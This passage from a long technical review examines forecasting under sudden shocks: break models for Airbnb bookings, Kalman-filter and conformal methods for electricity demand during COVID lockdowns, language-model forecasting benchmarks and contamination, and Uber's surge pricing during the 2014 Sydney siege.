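Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from including the break in the model, and the dummy variable did this almost as well as the gradual shift. Six months ahead, the dummy variable was more accurate. The gradual shift's advantage was that its forecast intervals contained the actual values about as often as they were supposed to. Katz attributes this to the gate, which makes the forecast account for uncertainty about the rest of the transition. Reliable intervals matter to a finance department deciding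 how much cash to keep in reserve.

The 28 forecasts provide less evidence than 28 independent tests would, because the same pandemic hit all four regions. The errors of the model without a break were almost identical across the regions, between 1.203 and 1.212. The code is public but Airbnb's booking data are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

The gradual shift also lost its advantage when Katz applied the models to lengths of stay. The share of stays of 28 nights or more jumped in mid-2020 and then partly fell back, and a gate that only rises can't follow that path. One month ahead, the dummy variable had an error of 0.212, against 0.247 for the gradual shift, and its coverage was slightly closer to 80% (83.0% against 85.7%). This is a problem for a model meant for pandemics, because Katz describes the period as a series of separate shocks that often reversed. The lead-time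 test ended before two of those shocks, the Delta and Omicron waves.

### Why the model could not help in March

The test starts in July because the model needs several months of data from after the shock. After one month, a small change in the shares could be nearly all of a small, fast shift or the start of a large, slow one, and only data from later months can show which. Someone also has to give the model the date of the break, which isn't necessary for methods that widen their intervals after each miss. Katz says his team spent the early months of the pandemic trying to understand the disruption before they could model it formally.

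A more flexible model would have needed even more data. Katz also tried a version of the gradual shift in which every share could influence every other, which added 144 parameters. Its one-month-ahead error was 1.461, worse than that of the model with no break, and its coverage fell to 44.6%.

His simulations are more reassuring, but they gave the model 60 months of data after the break, whereas Airbnb had only four when it would have made the July 2020 forecast. In 400 simulated series, the model recovered roughly the right direction in 77.5% of cases, and its 80% intervals for the average shares had close to the right coverage even in the others.

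### When a new model is worth its cost

A company in this position also has to decide when to replace its old model. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, an article by Katz from March 2026, treats this as a question of cost. Retraining takes engineers' time and computing, and the new version may turn out worse than the old one. Keeping the old model costs nothing extra if conditions haven't changed, but leads to bad decisions if they have. The company should therefore retrain when

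P(shift) > cost of changing the model / cost of keeping a stale one,

where P(shift) is the probability that conditions have really changed. The rule follows from comparing expected costs, since the expected loss from doing nothing is P(shift) multiplied by the cost of a stale model.

In Katz's example, retraining the model costs about $1,000 and stale forecasts cost $500 a day. If the company is certain that conditions have changed, retraining pays for itself after two days. If a stale model would otherwise stay in use for 20 days, it would cost $10,000, so a 10% probability of a shift is enough to justify retraining. If it would stay in use for only four days, the probability has to exceed 50%.

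In the earlier example with 1,000 markets, an alert from the 5% test had a 14% probability of reflecting a real change. If each market has its own model and the costs are those of the 20-day case, the airline should retrain after every alert, even though most are false. With the costs of the four-day case, it shouldn't retrain even after an alert from the 1% test, although 44% of those alerts are real.

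The rule assumes that retraining removes most of the error. It may not in the first weeks of a shock, because nearly all the training data would still come from before the change, as with the cancellation models' two-year training windows. If retraining removes only 10% of the daily loss, it saves $50 a day and takes 20 days to pay for itself. The company might do better to correct the forecast by hand and retrain later.

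Katz suggests estimating the benefit of retraining with a shadow model, a simple model trained on recent weeks and run alongside the main one. If the shadow model forecasts much better, conditions have probably changed and retraining should help. If both do badly, the problem may be in the inputs or the data processing. He also suggests assuming a higher probability of change around price changes, product launches and economic shocks, so that the company needs less evidence to act. His examples are invented, and he recommends that companies test the rule on past disruptions and quiet periods before relying on it. They would also have to estimate what a bad forecast costs, which he admits some organisations can't do.

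## Electricity demand in lockdown, and forecast ranges that widen after misses

Power grids can store very little electricity, so operators schedule power stations a day ahead from a forecast of demand. In spring 2020, lockdowns changed that demand within days. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, who worked for EDF, the main French electricity provider, tested several ways of correcting the French forecasts. The type of model EDF relies on usually had an average error of about 1%, but this rose to about 5% in the first weeks of lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

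The paper shows the fall in demand on a graph without giving a percentage. It also shows that the daily pattern of demand on working days came to resemble that of Saturdays. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) puts the fall that spring at more than 20% in countries such as Spain and Italy. Over the whole of 2020, French consumption fell by only 3.5% after correction for the weather, according to *Bilan électrique français 2020* (2021), the annual review by the grid operator RTE.

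### A fixed model, a filter and a week's notice from Italy

The EDF researchers started from a generalised additive model, which adds up separate curves for temperature, the time of year and other inputs. They trained one model for each half-hour of the day on data from January 2012 to August 2019. The inputs included demand on the previous day and a week earlier, so the forecasts reflected part of the fall in demand within a day. The models still forecast too much demand. For example, they had learned how demand normally rises from Sunday to Monday, but in lockdown Mondays were much more like weekends.

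To correct the model, the researchers used a Kalman filter, which adjusts it after each error. The adjustment is larger when the filter's current estimate is more uncertain. In the simplest case, the filter estimates a single correction to the forecast and changes it by the latest error multiplied by

*P* / (*P* + σ²),

where *P* is the variance of the estimated correction and σ² is the variance of ordinary forecast errors. Suppose ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt (GW) and the filter's estimate has one of 0.2 GW. If demand is 5 GW below the forecast, the filter lowers the next forecast by only 0.19 GW. An operator who knows that a lockdown has started can declare a break by raising *P* from 0.04 to 4. The filter then lowers the next forecast by 4 GW. *P* itself drops to 0.8 after that update, so the filter soon becomes steadier again. The French version adjusts ten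 numbers in this way, which scale the different parts of the model.

The table gives the average percentage error of each method.

| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Italian changes only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
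| Italian changes, then French data | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The filter with a break cut the error in the first month by 43%, but it had no French lockdown data on the first day. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so the researchers adjusted an Italian model to Italian data up to 15 March, scaled the changes to French consumption, and added them to the French model. On 16 and 17 March, the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 1,984 megawatts (MW) with the Italian changes, compared with 2,674 MW for the filter with a break and 3,005 MW for the fixed model.

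The advantage was brief. Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and by the second month the forecast using only the Italian changes was much worse than the fixed model's. Updating those changes with French data solved this problem, but a model adjusted only to French data did equally well over the first month, with an error of 2.78%. The Italian data were therefore useful mainly in the first days, when France had almost no data of its own.

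The weighted combination gave more weight to methods that had recently done well. It also benefited from including a poor forecast that treated every day as a Saturday. That forecast was too low, while most of the other methods forecast too much demand, and including it reduced the combination's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%.

These results come from a test on past data, and the researchers chose the break date and the Saturday rule after seeing what lockdown did. They also used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which makes every method look more accurate than it would have been a day ahead. The paper doesn't compare the methods with the forecasts EDF's experts corrected by hand, so it can't show how much an automatic correction would have improved on their work.

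### Why electricity is easier than hotel rooms

A grid operator knows within hours how much electricity people used. The first month of the French lockdown produced 1,488 half-hourly readings for measuring forecast errors. A hotel, by contrast, may wait weeks or months to learn whether its guests come.

The French readings also combine the electricity use of millions of homes and businesses, so random variation is small compared with the total. A hotel's numbers are much noisier. The size of the shock matters too, because an operator can gradually correct a model that is 5% wrong, but the collapse in air travel was far larger.

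### A competition almost a year after the shock

An international competition tested methods for forecasting electricity demand after the first lockdowns. Teams had to predict hourly demand in an undisclosed city area 16 to 40 hours ahead, for 30 days in January and February 2021. The organisers released the actual demand day by day, so teams could correct their models as an operator would. The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with a simple rule that copied demand from the latest complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday).

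*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, by Farrokhabadi and colleagues, reports that only nine of the twenty teams that finished did clearly better than the rule. Its leaderboard gives the winners an average error of 10.8 MW, against 15.5 MW for the rule. Average demand was about 1,100 MW, so the winners were off by about 1%.

The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude, were two of the three EDF researchers. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition on Post-covid Day-ahead Electricity Load* (2021) describes how they applied Kalman filters to several kinds of model and combined the forecasts. A fixed additive model had an error of 22.7 MW, well above the copying rule's, although it used weather forecasts and years of data. The filter reduced a linear model's error from 22.8 MW to 11.2 MW at its best setting. The combination's error was 10.9 MW, only slightly better than the best single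 model's, but the team couldn't have known in advance which model would be best. Florian Ziel, who finished third, also combined many models, as *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) describes.

For the additive model, a filter that allowed a break in March 2020 but otherwise assumed constant behaviour did worse than no filter, with an error of 28.4 MW. The same kind of filter had been among the best in the French study. It probably did worse here because demand had changed several more times by early 2021. The best settings allowed continuous change, with the amount of change estimated from 2020 data.

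The winners also changed their method by hand during the competition. On one day they relied on a single model because it had been the best in the previous week. If they had kept their first method throughout, their error would have been 10.51 MW instead of 10.84 MW. They concluded that they "should have trusted the aggregation's robustness." The difference is only 3%, over a single month, but it shows that a short run of good results can mislead even experienced forecasters.

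The competition is weaker evidence about the first days of a shock, because the teams had about ten months of data from after the lockdowns began. Farrokhabadi and colleagues also say it isn't clear whether the methods would cope with a different event.

In the winter of 2022–23, people and businesses in France saved energy during a supply crisis. Demand was about 11% lower than expected for the temperature and season, according to *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025). *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) found that mobile phone data on people's movements significantly improved the best existing forecasts in that period.

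### A range based on past errors

All these methods are meant to improve the forecast itself, whereas conformal prediction keeps the forecast as it is and adds a prediction interval based on the size of past errors. It works with any forecasting model and doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve.

Suppose an operator wants a 90% interval and has 99 past errors from days that were not used to train the model. The operator sorts the errors by size, ignoring their sign, and takes the 90th smallest. If this is 1.5 GW and tomorrow's forecast is 60 GW, the interval runs from 58.5 to 61.5 GW. If tomorrow is like the past days, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest and falling within the interval. The same is true for a poor model, but its intervals are wider because its errors are larger.

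The argument depends on exchangeability, the condition that the order of the days carries no information. A shock breaks this condition. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) gives an example from Australia, where the electricity market began settling trades every five minutes in October 2021. A fixed 90% interval based on errors from before the change covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days.

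### Three misses and an unbounded interval

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a way to widen the interval after misses. Instead of always using the target miss rate to choose the interval, their method uses a working rate and updates it after every outcome:

new miss rate = old miss rate + step × (target − miss).

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. A lower working rate means a wider interval. At a rate of 0.10, the method uses the 90th percentile of past errors, and at 0.01 it uses the 99th.

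With a target of 0.10 and a step of 0.05, a miss changes the working rate by 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = −0.045. A hit changes it by 0.05 × 0.10 = +0.005, so it takes nine hits to undo one miss. Three misses in a row take the rate from 0.10 to 0.055, then to 0.010, then to −0.035. No percentile corresponds to a negative miss rate, so the method returns an unbounded interval, which includes every possible level of demand.

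An unbounded interval can't miss, so the next seven outcomes count as hits and bring the working rate back to zero, whether or not the shock is over. If the list of past errors still contains only errors from before the shock, the widest bounded interval it can produce may miss again. In the worst case, one bounded interval misses, nine unbounded intervals follow, and the pattern repeats. Coverage is then exactly 90%, but none of the intervals is useful. Adding new errors to the list prevents this pattern, because large errors from the shock soon allow a wide but bounded interval.

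A smaller step makes the interval steadier but slower to widen. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their tests, three misses lower the working rate only from 0.10 to 0.0865, and it takes 23 in a row to make the interval unbounded. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) reports that, with a large step, the width of the intervals jumped from one forecast to the next, although their coverage and average width looked similar to those of a steadier method.

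### What the guarantee covers

Gibbs and Candès prove that the average miss rate approaches the target in the long run, however the data change. Over *T* forecasts, the difference is at most

(max(*r*, 1 − *r*) + γ) / (*T*γ),

where *r* is the starting rate and γ is the step. With a start of 0.10 and a step of 0.05, this is 19/*T*. After 30 daily forecasts, the limit is 63 percentage points, so it allows the intervals to miss on more than two days in three. It takes 1,900 forecasts, or more than five years, to bring the limit down to one point. With the smaller step of 0.005 it would take about 50 years. These are worst cases, and coverage will usually recover much sooner, but the guarantee doesn't promise that it will.

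*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than that of ordinary conformal prediction. The guarantee does not ensure coverage in the first days of a shock, because the interval widens only after it has missed, and it does not limit how wide the interval can get.

Delayed outcomes make the adaptive method much less suitable for hotels. Suppose a hotel forecasts each night's occupancy 60 days ahead, with a step of 0.05. When a border closes, it has already issued forecasts for the next 60 nights. If all of them miss, the working rate falls to −2.6 and would take 520 hits to return to zero, so the hotel would have unbounded intervals for well over a year. It could limit how far the rate falls, but would then lose the simple guarantee.

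### Should an unbounded interval call a person?

When a forecast interval widens until it includes every possible value, an operator can't use it to schedule power stations, and a hotel can't use it to set an overbooking limit. Somebody has to choose another basis for the decision, so it makes sense to treat an unbounded interval as an alert.

An unbounded interval would be a fairly good alert for large shocks. With a step of 0.05 and a working rate of 0.10, a daily forecast would produce one after three misses. In calm conditions, a single forecast would give a false alarm about once a year, if its errors are independent and the list of past errors describes them correctly. But a company with 1,000 markets would get almost three false alarms a day. The statistical tests that airlines can run on their bookings have the same problem.

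The alert also depends on the step, which the operator may have chosen for other reasons. With a step of 0.005, the alert would come after more than three weeks of daily misses, and a moderate shock might widen the interval without making it infinite. Some later versions of the method adjust the width directly instead of the miss rate, so their intervals grow after misses but don't suddenly become infinite. An operator who wants a warning should therefore also count recent misses, which works with any version.

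Above all, the alert shouldn't switch itself off, because the seven automatic hits after three misses are not evidence that demand is back to normal. The operator should keep the alert on until someone has compared the forecast with actual demand and found the cause. The software also needs a rule for what to do until someone responds, such as using a manual forecast prepared in advance or adding reserve capacity.

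### Recent tests on electricity demand and prices

*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compares six adaptive methods on 2,000 half-hourly readings of electricity demand in New South Wales from 1996. All six had coverage between 92.7% and 95%, but their longest run of misses ranged from one to seven. DtACI, which chooses its step automatically, produced some unbounded intervals, so its average width was infinite, although its median width was similar to the others'. An operator looking only at coverage and median width would not have noticed the runs of misses or the unbounded intervals. The readings cover about six weeks, so this is mainly a test of everyday behaviour.

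Several researchers are trying to make the methods recover faster. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) argues that most existing versions adapt slowly because of how they are trained and updated. Li considers the special case where the date of the change is known beforehand. This often applies to lockdowns, since governments usually announce them at least a few hours ahead.

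Li distinguishes what an operator needs from a 90% forecast interval from what an auditor needs. An operator buying power for tomorrow needs the next interval to have a 90% chance of containing the outcome, while an auditor reviewing the last quarter needs about 10% of the intervals to have missed. Intervals that are too narrow for half the quarter and too wide for the other half can satisfy the auditor even though none of them had the 90% chance the operator needed.

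Li proposes that the operator discard all errors from before the break and build the interval only from new ones. After a large simulated shift, the coverage of the 50th interval was on average within 3.5 percentage points of 90%, compared with 5.2 for the best of five adaptive methods that were not given the date of the break. Because the method starts with so little data, the first interval after the restart is unbounded. Halving the expected gap in coverage takes four times as many errors.

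On real data, the advantage mostly disappeared. After an electricity market reform, the restarted interval did better than two of the five adaptive methods, but not better than the original one by Gibbs and Candès. After a series of policy decisions, it did worse than all five. Li also restarted the adaptive method itself at nine announced breaks in power markets and at a central bank, and found a detectable gain only at the one large break. Knowing the date of a change is therefore not enough to justify a restart. If the change is small, the old errors are still useful, and discarding them makes the intervals worse.

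Electricity prices are a harder test than demand because they can rise to several times their usual level within hours. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, studied hourly day-ahead prices in Great Britain over a full year held back from training. A standard benchmark model's 90% intervals contained the actual price in 89.3% of all hours, but in only 6% of the hours when the price was above £200 per megawatt-hour. There were 52 such hours in 2025, or 0.6% of the year, so missing all of them would hardly change overall coverage.

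Conformal recalibration brought a neural network's overall coverage to the target but raised its coverage of the expensive hours only from 12% to 19%, because it applied one correction to every hour. This makes the intervals slightly wider on quiet nights and expensive evenings alike, without indicating which evenings are likely to be expensive. Adaptive versions can correct average coverage when conditions change, and Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite work by Brusaferri and colleagues that raised coverage in European markets from about 74% to the target of 80%. But an average over time can still hide poor coverage in expensive hours. *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques* (2025), a review, also finds that conformal methods do well in general but need more work on extreme price swings.

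Combining different models worked better. A quantile regression forest, which builds its range from past prices in similar conditions, covered 71% of the expensive hours. Agrawal and O'Sullivan combined it with the neural network and the benchmark. The combined intervals covered 65% of those hours, were no wider on average than before, and were more accurate overall. The forest did well because the training data already contained price spikes. Its range can't extend beyond the highest price in those data, so it can't prepare an operator for a record price.

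## Forecasting models that read about the event

Most of the forecasting methods so far detect a shock through numbers, so they can react only once demand has begun to change. A hotel manager who hears that the border will close on Friday can adjust the forecast before guests cancel. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can combine such news with a table of past bookings to produce a forecast. But the model still has to estimate how many guests will cancel. Many tests measure only whether a model can use the news of an event or apply an effect that somebody else has worked out, not whether it can estimate the effect itself.

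Researchers usually compare language models with pretrained time-series models, which are large neural networks trained on many kinds of series, such as traffic, weather and electricity use. These models can forecast a new series from its past values without further training, but their standard versions take only numbers as input.

### A cash machine in a closed building

In *Context is Key*, Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) built 71 forecasting tasks in which an accurate forecast requires a text as well as past values. For most tasks, they took a real series, such as road traffic or electricity use, chose a period to forecast, and wrote a short text by hand. If the text announced an event, they changed the future values to match it. Other members of the team reviewed each task, and in a later check human raters judged the text useful in about 95% of their ratings.

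One task is to forecast daily withdrawals from a cash machine in England. According to the accompanying text, the building that contains the machine is closed for eight days from 5 September 1997. A model given only the numbers would continue the usual pattern through the closure. To use the text correctly, a model has to infer that nobody can reach the machine, forecast zero withdrawals for those eight days, and keep the usual pattern for the others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did this in the published example.

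In another task, a heatwave raises a city's electricity consumption to about five times its usual level for about three hours. The text gives the start, duration and size of the surge, so a model that expects 100 kilowatts on a normal evening only has to forecast about 500. Both tasks therefore test whether a model can apply an effect that is stated or obvious. News of a border closure, by contrast, usually gives the date but not the share of guests who will cancel.

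### How the score treats uncertainty

Each model makes 25 forecasts for every version of a task, and their spread expresses its uncertainty. The score starts from the continuous ranked probability score, which for one point in time is

E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|,

where *y* is the outcome and *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the model's forecasts. The first term is the average error, and the second gives credit for spread. Lower scores are better.

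Suppose a hotel expects 192 guests, the border closes, and 80 come. A model that always forecasts 192, as if the border were still open, scores 112 (lower is better). One that lowers its forecast too far, always to 20, scores 60. One that spreads its forecasts evenly between 0 and 192 scores about 17. A model should therefore give a wide range when its input reports the closure but not the effect on guest numbers.

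Williams and colleagues also give the days affected by the event half the weight in the average error, however few they are. If a model's error is 20 withdrawals a day on eight closed days and 4 a day on twenty open days, the plain average is 8.6, but the benchmark's average is 12. They add a penalty for forecasts that break limits stated in the text, and rescale the result so that tasks in different units are comparable.

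### Large gains and a few absurd forecasts

The table shows results for models from 2024 and for ARIMA. A severe failure is a forecast that misses by at least five times the range of the actual values. Failure counts are out of 355 task versions.

| Model | Score with text | Score without text | Severe failures with text | Severe failures without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 0.159 | 0.473 | 0 | 9 |
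| GPT-4o | 0.274 | 0.441 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.286 | 0.470 | 1 | 4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.523 | 0.712 | 7 | 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.463 | 0.305 | 7 | 0 |
| Chronos-Large (pretrained, numbers only) | – | 0.326 | – | 1 |
| ARIMA (numbers only) | – | 0.475 | – | 2 |

The largest Llama model did far better than Chronos when given the text but worse without it, so its advantage came from the text. On tasks with information about the future, such as a closure, its score improved from 0.392 to 0.075. Qwen, the smallest model in the table, got worse with the text.

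GPT-4o had the second-best average rank of all the models, just behind the largest Llama model, but five severe failures made its average score much worse. Williams and colleagues capped each failure at a score of 5, yet the five failures still account for more than a quarter of GPT-4o's unweighted average. At the same rate, an airline forecasting 1,000 markets each day would get about 14 absurd forecasts a day. A simple limit would catch many of them, but not forecasts that are wrong but plausible. For example, a hotel with 200 rooms can reject a forecast of 1,000 guests.

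The prompting method also mattered. The models in the table wrote the whole forecast in one reply. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct instead had to continue the series one value at a time, it had 18 severe failures when given the text and one without it.

Models can also give weight to information that doesn't apply. In one experiment, GPT-4o forecast unemployment in an American county. It scored 0.058 with state figures labelled correctly and 0.056 with the same figures labelled as another state's, so the label made practically no difference. A model that treats every report as relevant may cut a hotel's forecast because of a closure in another country.

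### Newer models that receive the size of the change

Language models have improved greatly since 2024, but the newest results still depend on what information the models receive. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Salesforce published in October, contains 10,000 forecasting problems from 20 public datasets. It gives each model a list of effects instead of a news report. The list includes the overall trend and range, and might specify that the level will fall by a given amount between two dates. AI agents and checking software derived these effects from the actual future values, so the models receive part of the answer.

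In the table, a score of 1 matches a simple rule that repeats the last seasonal cycle, and lower is better.

| Model | Past values only | With the effects |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 (pretrained) | 0.780 | – |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.795 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 0.953 | 0.565 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 1.109 | 0.781 |
| MoiraiAgent (GPT-5.6 Sol with tools) | 0.782 | 0.497 |

Without the effects, both language models did worse than the pretrained models, even though the researchers had kept only problems that were hard for pretrained models. With the effects, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than any model that used only past values.

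In problems with a lasting change of level, a list of local changes reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error by two thirds, from 0.890 to 0.294. In problems with a change in the seasonal pattern, the error fell only from 0.975 to 0.914. A hotel that loses half its guests for a month would resemble the first case, and one whose business travellers stop coming on weekdays would resemble the second.

The language models also often returned the wrong number of values when forecasts were long. On medium-length problems, GPT-5.6 Sol returned the right number only 39% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 only 2%, so the researchers cut or padded the other forecasts. MoiraiAgent avoids this problem by having a language model use code to edit a forecast from a pretrained model, Moirai-2. The edits can be crude, such as replacing a gradual recovery with a straight line, but the forecast always has the right length.

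### Pretrained models after a break

A pretrained model that reads only numbers has no advance information about a closure, but it may adjust well afterwards. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), another paper from October, compares TimesFM-3 with classical methods on simulated series, including one with a sudden structural break. The classical methods' 80% intervals contained 97% to almost 100% of outcomes, because the break had inflated their estimates of ordinary variation. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89% of outcomes.

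This is a good result for TimesFM-3, but the history given to the models evidently already included the break, so the test covers forecasts made after a shock has become visible. A simulated break is also cleaner than a real one, which may arrive in several waves. TimesFM-3's coverage averaged between 80% and 83% across all nine kinds of series, but ranged from 58% to 92% in individual tests.

Forecasts of real demand show similar unevenness without any shock. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) examines forecasts of daily bike rentals by Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5. Errors were much larger in summer, when demand peaks, and coverage rose and fell over time. As with the adaptive intervals for electricity, average coverage can be correct even when the intervals miss many times in a row.

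### Knowing the event without knowing its effect

A more realistic test gives the model a report of a real event and leaves it to estimate the effect. In *World2TS* (October 2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues used web searches and human review to link 1,159 events to time series on electricity, transport, health and other subjects. They tested GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and CastFSR-Zero, a system that chooses a numerical model and adjusts its forecast. The models received only events from before the start of the forecast.

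The added information reduced the error in 49 of 54 comparisons. The comparisons combine three forecasters, six series and three measures of error, so they are not independent. The models with event reports also received a description of the series and extra instructions, so the reports may not account for all of the improvement. On Australian electricity demand, GPT-5.6's average error fell by 17.8% but was still about 50% higher than that of PatchTST, a numerical model trained on the same series.

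Two of the published cases show why predicting an event's effect is harder than recognizing the event. In the first, the US health agency CDC had switched from daily to weekly reporting. The history already included a week under the new schedule, so the model could copy its pattern, and its error fell by 96.7%. In the second, the model had information about a storm that had caused power cuts, but its forecast overestimated how long they would hold down demand. This raised its error by 93.1% compared with the forecast from numbers alone.

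Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between forecasting direction and amount with *LEAF*, a Google benchmark first posted in May. They tested 16 language models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok. Verified news improved the proprietary models' forecasts of direction (whether a series would rise or fall) by 30% relative to forecasts without news. But when forecasting exact values, most of the 16 models did only about as well as pretrained time-series models, even with informative text.

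The researchers also asked 47 specialists to check the labels that Gemini 3.1 Pro had attached to 500 events. The specialists agreed with about 90% of its labels for whether an event was good or bad for the series, but with only 17.3% of its explanations of why the event would have an effect. The researchers therefore kept these explanations out of the forecasting tests. A fluent explanation of why a closure will cut bookings by 40% isn't evidence that the drop will be that large.

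Sometimes the right answer is that nobody can yet estimate the effect. Neither *World2TS* nor *Context is Key* can show whether a model would tell its operator this, because the instructions in *World2TS* require a fixed number of values and nothing else, and the main prompt in *Context is Key* forbids comments. A model can still express doubt in *Context is Key* by varying its 25 forecasts, and the score rewards this. The *World2TS* score uses a single value for each date, so a model gains nothing by expressing uncertainty.

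### Tests on a pandemic the model has already read about

Suppose a researcher gives a 2026 language model the number of US air passengers up to February 2020 and a news report about a new virus, and asks for a forecast for April. The model's training data probably included the 96% fall in traffic, a problem called contamination. An accurate forecast may simply repeat that data, so the test can't show how the model would have responded in March 2020.

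A model that reads only numbers can have the same advantage. *TS-Arena* (2025) gives the example of a model pretrained on a city's bus use that then forecasts metro use over the same months. The metro data may be new to the model, but the bus data already showed when people stopped travelling. Removing the test series from the training data is therefore not enough to remove the advantage. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that how much this advantage improves results is largely unknown, and calls for test periods later than all the training data.

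Tan and colleagues found that, on tasks about the direction of share prices, language models performed on average 147% better for dates before the end of their training data than for later dates. Shares are very hard to predict, so a small amount of remembered information can make a large relative difference, and the figure may not apply to hotel demand. News searches can also leak information from after the forecast date. Without fact-checking, 8.6% of the events the researchers examined contained such information. Checks by two further AI agents reduced this to 1.6%.

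*World2TS* is vulnerable to contamination. Its electricity series ends in 2015 and its pedestrian counts in 2020, so the training data of models from 2026 could include both. The researchers blocked web searches, but this doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Comparing the same model with and without the added information helps only partly, because the description of the series may name the place and make the data easier to recall.

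Several tests avoid the problem or reduce it:

- *LEAF* uses only data from after the models' training ended, and its researchers keep adding new data.
- *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) presents TimesX, a benchmark with dated tasks that researchers can refresh automatically. It recommends testing a model only on tasks from after its knowledge ends.
- *TS-Arena* has the strictest rule, because participants must submit their forecasts before the outcomes exist.
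- *Context is Key* uses recent data where possible and adds noise to some older series. Its invented events also help, since no model can remember the closure of a building that never closed. But the researchers chose the effects of those events themselves.

A recent test period is useful only if it contains a shock. The cancellations in Dubai in March 2026 would suit a model whose training data ended before the war began. Its training text would cover the pandemic and earlier wars, which a hotel manager would also know about. The test would therefore show how well the model applies past crises to a new one, but not how it would handle an event unlike anything in its training text.

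## Automatic pricing during emergencies

In 2020, pricing systems cut fares when almost nobody would travel at any price. A system that sets prices from demand can also fail in the opposite way, by charging people more when an emergency forces many of them to flee or cancels their flights, and they all need transport or a room at once. In the best-known case, fares on the ride-hailing service Uber rose during a hostage siege in Sydney in December 2014.

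### From ride requests to a higher fare

Uber's surge pricing multiplies the normal fare when an area has too few cars. In outline, the software raises the multiplier when ride requests outnumber available cars. Riders see the higher fare and decide whether to pay it, wait or travel another way. Drivers see that they can earn more in the area, and some go there. The software keeps comparing requests with cars and lowers the multiplier as the shortage eases.

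Suppose an area has 100 available cars, and a concert ends and 200 people request a ride. Suppose also that doubling the fare reduces requests by 29% and brings in 41% more cars. At twice the normal fare, about 141 people still want a ride and about 141 cars are available, so the multiplier settles at 2. More generally, if *R* is the number of requests and *C* the number of cars at the normal fare, the multiplier that balances them is

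*m* = (*R*/*C*)^(1/(*a* + *b*)),

where *a* measures how strongly riders respond to the fare and *b* how strongly drivers do. In the example, both are 0.5.

Now suppose the 200 people are running from a gunman and drivers stay away, so *b* is zero. The multiplier rises to 4, but there are still only 100 rides. If the riders also have few other ways to leave, so *a* is only 0.25, the multiplier rises to 16. The price is far higher than after the concert, even though the number of requests is the same.

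### Sydney, 15 December 2014

On a Monday morning, an armed man took hostages in a café in Sydney's central business district. The order of events comes from press reports and Uber's account, *An Apology* (Curran, 2014).

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monday morning | People request rides out of the district, and surge pricing starts automatically. |
| First hours of the siege | Fares reach four times the normal level, with a minimum of A$100 (US$82). Riders complain on Twitter. |
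| While fares are high | Uber Sydney tweets that fares have increased to encourage more drivers to come. |
| Later on Monday | Uber offers free rides out of the district and promises refunds. |
| 23 December | Uber apologises and calls its failure to stop surge pricing immediately "the wrong decision". |

The fare figures come from NDTV's *Uber in Damage Control Mode After Hiking Prices Amid Sydney Siege* (2014). Kedmey (2014) reports in *This is how Uber's 'surge pricing' works* that the complaints began shortly after the gunman entered the café. Uber says it "quickly reversed course", but SFist (2014) reports that the company first defended its prices and changed course only after a public outcry. Uber's apology gives no clock times, so readers can't tell from it how long the delay was.

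In the end, nobody paid to leave the district that Monday, and Uber refunded all the surge fares from earlier in the day. The refunds didn't help anyone who had seen an A$100 fare and decided not to ride.

### The right count and the wrong price

In this case, the software correctly detected that many people wanted rides and few cars were available. If a model had forecast 200 requests and 200 had come, its error would have been zero and its prediction interval would have contained the outcome. A statistical alarm might have reported an unusual jump in demand, but it would not have distinguished the emergency from the end of a concert.

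The forecast lacked the cause of the demand. A language model reading the news could have recognised the siege, but it could also have predicted that still more people would want to leave, and the pricing software would then have raised fares further. The company therefore also needs a rule, separate from the forecast, for what it may charge people in danger.

### Do higher fares bring more cars?

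During the siege, an Uber spokesperson told CNNMoney (2014) that surge pricing stayed in place only to encourage more drivers to come online and pick up passengers from the area. This works in the concert example, where the higher fare adds 41 rides. Fortune (2016) later wrote that the argument made sense according to market theory.

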